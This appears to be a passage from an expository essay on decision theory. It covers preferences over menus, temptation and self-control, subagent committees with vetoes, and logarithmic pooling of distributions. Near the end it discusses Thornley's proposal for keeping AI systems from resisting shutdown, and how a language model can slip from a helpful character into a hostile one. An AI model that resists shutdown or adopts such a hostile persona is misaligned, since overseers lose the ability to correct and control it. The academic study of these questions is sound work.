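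These later selves are far from unique. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example with three dishes in which the person always prefers the longer menu and doesn't care what is on it. Two quite different groups of selves, A and B, fit her equally well:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
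| fish | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| steak | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With group A, a menu of one dish is worth 4, a menu of two is worth 5 and the full menu is worth 6. With group B, the same menus are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both groups rank menus by length alone, although no self in one group has the same preferences as any self in the other. Combining all six selves also gives this ranking, so one can't measure her uncertainty by counting selves.

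Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus include lotteries. For example, suppose a menu has soup and a coin toss between fish and steak, and we add a coin toss between soup and fish. For group A, the menu is worth 5 with or without the addition, because every self likes something already there at least as much as the new lottery. For group B, the value rises from 4.5 to 5, because B2 values the new lottery at 1.5 and everything else on the menu at 1. Asking her about this pair of menus would distinguish the two groups.

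Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini prove that if each later self ranks lotteries by expected utility, the set of possible later preferences is essentially unique. A person's preferences over menus can be represented this way if they meet some standard conditions and she doesn't care whether she may also randomise between the items on a menu. The number of selves then measures her uncertainty. The selves' probabilities are not determined, because a self that is twice as likely but has preferences half as strong adds the same amount to a menu's value. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues later published a correction, because two of the representation theorems needed stronger conditions than the paper had stated.

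Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether the person really foresees these selves. They wanted to model people who know that their picture of the future is incomplete. Such a person may be unable to list what could happen, but still choose menus as if she had a list of how she might feel about the results.

### When a shorter menu is better

Kreps assumed that extra options never hurt. Dekel and colleagues drop this assumption and allow selves that count against a menu, so that the menu is worth less when it has something they like. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, study the simplest case, in which a person is tempted by something she would rather not choose. They give each option x a value u(x), which is what it is worth when nothing else is available, and a temptation v(x). The value of a menu A is

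U(A) = max over x in A of (u(x) + v(x)) − max over y in A of v(y).

She chooses the option with the largest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference between the strongest temptation on the menu and the temptation of the option she chooses.

Suppose a salad has u = 3 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 0 and v = 2.

| menu | what she eats | value |
|---|---|---|
| salad only | salad | 3 + 0 − 0 = 3 |
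| salad and burger | salad | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 |
| burger only | burger | 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 |

She eats the salad whether or not the burger is available, but resisting the burger lowers her utility by 2. She would therefore give up as much as 2 units of utility to go to a restaurant without burgers, even though no other player will react to her commitment. If the burger's temptation were 4, she would give in, and the longer menu would be worth 0.

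This is consistent with the result that deleting rows never raises an agent's guaranteed payoff, because that result assumes that an outcome is worth the same whatever the alternatives were. Here, a salad is worth 3 or 1 depending on the menu. A frame can represent her only if its worlds record the menu, as in "salad, no burger available" and "salad, burger resisted". In such a frame, choosing the restaurant is one of her options in the morning, and deleting any of those options can't help her.

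Strotz's planner, who expects a later self to reject her plan, also gains from commitment. Gul and Pesendorfer's person has the same preferences throughout, so she is clearly better off without the burger on the menu, whereas with conflicting selves one has to decide whose preferences count. The two accounts also predict different choices between menus. If the later self took whatever tempted it most, the menu with both dishes would be just as bad as the burger alone. Someone who ranks that menu strictly between the salad alone and the burger alone has self-control.

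Gul and Pesendorfer's main condition, Set Betweenness, generalises this ranking. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then she likes the combined menu at most as much as A and at least as much as B. Together with standard conditions on preferences over menus of lotteries, Set Betweenness is equivalent to the formula.

The formula also fixes u and v almost completely. If the person has self-control, neither function is constant, and neither is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other, the only allowed changes are multiplying both by the same positive number and adding a constant to each. Doubling v alone, for example, would turn the 2 for the burger into a 4, and she would give in. If she never has any self-control, the two functions can be rescaled separately, because the strength of the temptation doesn't matter if she always yields to it.

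In Dekel and colleagues' terms, the formula has two selves. Satisfying the one with preferences u + v counts in favour of a menu, and satisfying the one with preferences v counts against it. Allowing only two selves is restrictive. Suppose someone prefers a healthy snack, with u = 3, to a sweet or a salty one, each with u = 0. She will crave either sugar or salt, with equal probability, but she doesn't yet know which. The craving will have strength v = 2. A menu of the healthy snack and one other is worth 1 if she craves the other snack and 3 if she doesn't, so it is worth 2 on average. A menu of all three is worth 1, because it always includes the snack she craves. Combining two menus worth 2 therefore gives a menu worth less than either, which Set Betweenness forbids.

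Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that Set Betweenness excludes plausible kinds of temptation, some of which may matter in applications, and they propose two conditions to replace it. Gul and Pesendorfer had acknowledged that temptation might be random or build up as a menu gets longer. They kept Set Betweenness so that any departure from ordinary choice would be due to temptation alone.

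### A committee in which everyone has a veto

The agents split into selves so far can compare any two menus, but some agents have gaps in their preferences. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes an agent who prefers pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese pizza, and likes having both toppings best. If it has a pizza with only one of the toppings, it won't trade it for a pizza with only the other. It isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent would be willing to swap back and forth.

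Wentworth represents this agent as a committee of two members who must both approve any change:

| | pepperoni member | mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| cheese | 0 | 0 |
| pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

A member vetoes any trade that lowers its own utility. The pepperoni member therefore blocks a change from pepperoni to mushrooms, and the mushroom member blocks the reverse. Nobody can exploit the committee through a cycle of trades, because no member accepts a loss.

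Any preferences over finitely many options have such a committee if they contain no cycles. Each member scores the options on one dimension, and the agent prefers B to A when B scores at least as high as A on every dimension and higher on at least one. The smallest number of dimensions needed is called the order dimension. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

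The couple with the shortlist would behave differently if each could veto a move. With the orders x, y, z and z, y, x, every move from one flat to another makes one of them worse off, so that person vetoes it. If they already live in y, they stay there, although neither would shortlist y when choosing from all three. The veto rule describes which changes an agent accepts, and the union of favourites describes what it picks from a set, so you need to know the rule as well as the members to rebuild the agent.

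The committee isn't unique either. An agent with no preference between any of three options could have members who rank them x, y, z and z, y, x, but any other ranking and its reverse would work equally well. A reader of *Why Subagents?* pointed out that, in general, many different committees can express the same preferences. Wentworth nevertheless conjectures that people are better described as committees than as maximisers of a single utility function, because their choices often depend on how they reached their current position.

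His other example is financial markets. A market's behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, and the traders never agree to a pure redistribution. Two markets with the same prices can therefore respond differently to the same offer, and no single utility function describes either of them.

### Would the committee give up its vetoes?

Four years later, Wentworth withdrew part of this argument. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, claim that such a committee would do better by committing in advance to a complete ranking. They imagine sharing a pizza and having these utilities:

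| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| cheese | 0 | 0 |
| mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the proposed contract, each gives up that veto, which leaves a complete ranking from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

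To see the gain, suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, they get one offer of anchovy, and if they have anchovy, one offer of pepperoni.

| | with vetoes | with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| they start with mushroom | mushroom | anchovy |
| they start with anchovy | anchovy | pepperoni |
| David's average | 2 | 2.5 |
| John's average | 1.5 | 2 |

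Anchovy is as likely as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, which both prefer. If they instead started with a 3/4 chance of anchovy, the full contract would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. They can fix this by drawing lots when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with probability 1/3. The chance of anchovy then stays at 3/4, while David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

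The argument applies whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. They show that if an agent has no such trio of options, a utility function can describe it by giving equal utility to options it doesn't rank. Wentworth's original pizza agent has no such trio. The only options it doesn't rank are pepperoni and mushroom. It prefers each of these to cheese, and prefers the two together to either alone, so its committee has nothing to gain from a contract.

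They list several premises, including that the members expect the same offers. Suppose instead that, in the simple case, David thinks the chance of starting with mushroom is 0.2 and John thinks it is 0.6. Let John give up his veto with probability p and David with probability q. David expects to gain 0.4p − 0.8q, so he wants q to be less than half of p. John expects to gain 0.8q − 0.6p, so he wants q to be more than three quarters of p. No contract of this form suits them both, although they might find a deal that included a bet on the offers.

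The members also have to plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, since they never accept a worse pizza in order to exchange it later. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could fit a system whose preferences were tuned in advance by a designer or by evolution. Otherwise the contract has to cover how much each pizza is worth as a means of getting another, which changes over time and with new information. Bargaining may also fail in practice. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, no voluntary arrangement without a subsidy can in general guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

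The argument also depends on what counts as an improvement. The contract is better for John and David only when they compare overall probabilities, before they know where they will start. Neither row of the last table leaves them with a pizza that they both prefer to the one they would have had, since anchovy isn't jointly better than mushroom and pepperoni isn't jointly better than anchovy. Two people with utilities like these would sign the contract, but an agent whose preferences just have gaps might judge each case separately, and then it would have no reason to sign it.

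The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument considers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. Suppose an agent has mushroom, prefers pepperoni, and can only trade mushroom for anchovy now and anchovy for pepperoni later. If it uses the veto, it refuses the first trade and keeps mushroom. If it looks ahead, it makes both trades, and it needs no other preference to do so.

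An agent that can't foresee the offers could follow a rule of never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. After swapping pepperoni for anchovy, it would refuse mushroom because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom, though it might have accepted mushroom if it had started with anchovy. The rule protects the agent from a sure loss without requiring it to fill the gaps in its preferences.

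Thornley's objection succeeds against the claim that gaps in an agent's preferences force it to waste opportunities, but the agent can still gain from planning. Suppose it can choose a plan for its whole future, knows the probabilities and may randomise. If no other plan is better for every subagent, the chosen plan maximises some weighted sum of the subagents' utilities. An agent that follows such a plan acts as if it had a complete ranking for that future. Its preferences don't determine the weights, though, and it could have used different weights if it had faced other offers.

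The question matters for AI safety because Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training AI systems to have incomplete preferences, so that they remain useful but don't resist being switched off. The idea is that a system with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown has no reason to give anything up to get either. Wentworth and Lorell wrote their argument partly in response, since a system that completed its own preferences could lose this property. They conclude that the proposal must get around their argument, and one way to try is through the choice of decision rule.

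### Pooling the parts into one distribution

A weighted sum of utilities is also the starting point of *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which treats an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The distribution serves as both forecast and goal, because an outcome's utility is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. Adding up the subagents' utilities with weights β₁, …, βₙ that sum to one, and turning the result back into probabilities, gives the logarithmic pool

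P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The alternative is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities.

A subagent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool's distribution than under its own. Suppose two subagents with equal weights both assign pizza a probability of 80 per cent. One assigns 19 per cent to soup and 1 per cent to curry, and the other assigns 1 per cent to soup and 19 per cent to curry.

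| | pizza | soup | curry | expected utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup lover alone | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 |
| curry lover alone | 80% | 1% | 19% | −0.54 |
| logarithmic pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.51 |
| linear pool | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |

In the logarithmic pool, each subagent in effect blocks the other's second choice, and the probability goes to the dish they both like. In the linear pool, each has to accept the other's second choice a tenth of the time.

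The paper proves that a linear pool cannot benefit some members without harming others. A linear pool amounts to drawing one member at random and letting its distribution decide. The weighted average of everyone's utility is then at most the drawn member's own utility, because the expected logarithm under a distribution is highest for that distribution itself. Averaging over the draws shows that the members' weighted average gain is at most zero.

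With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool also fails to benefit every member. An agent that gives pizza a probability above one half gains only if the pool gives pizza a higher probability than the agent does. But the pool's probability lies between those of its two members, so they can't both gain. With three or more outcomes, pooling can benefit every member of some groups, as the table shows, but there are other groups for which no choice of weights works.

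By this measure of benefit, the soup lover would be happier still with pizza for certain, which has an expected utility of −0.22. Oddly, then, it doesn't maximise its own utility even when it is alone, and part of its gain from the pool comes from putting more probability on its favourite. An agent that gave soup 19 per cent because it wanted soup about one day in five would not regard this as a gain.

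A pool that benefits an agent does not always benefit its parts. We can split the soup lover into two halves of equal weight whose logarithmic pool is the original. The first half gives pizza, soup and curry 50, 47.5 and 2.5 per cent, and the second gives them about 94, 5.6 and 0.3 per cent. The pool with the curry lover stays the same. The soup lover gains from that pool, but the first half's expected utility falls from −0.79 to −0.84 and the second's from −0.24 to −0.48. The paper proves that this can happen in general, so whether everyone benefits depends on how far we divide the agents.

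This decomposition is also the least unique of those considered here. Any distribution with at least two outcomes can be formed by pooling any number of distinct subagents from two upwards. For example, an agent that gives two outcomes 50 per cent each could consist of two subagents with 90/10 and 10/90 splits, or two with 60/40 and 40/60 splits. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but the first involves much more internal conflict.

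The paper applies the theory to language models that play a helpful character, which it calls Luigi, and sometimes slip into a hostile one, Waluigi. If Luigi's weight increases while the model's overall distribution stays close to what it was, either other characters on Luigi's side must lose weight or at least one character opposed to Luigi must gain weight. The result assumes small changes and a given list of characters. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't identify such characters inside any actual model, and the components in its mathematics need not be ones a person could recognise.
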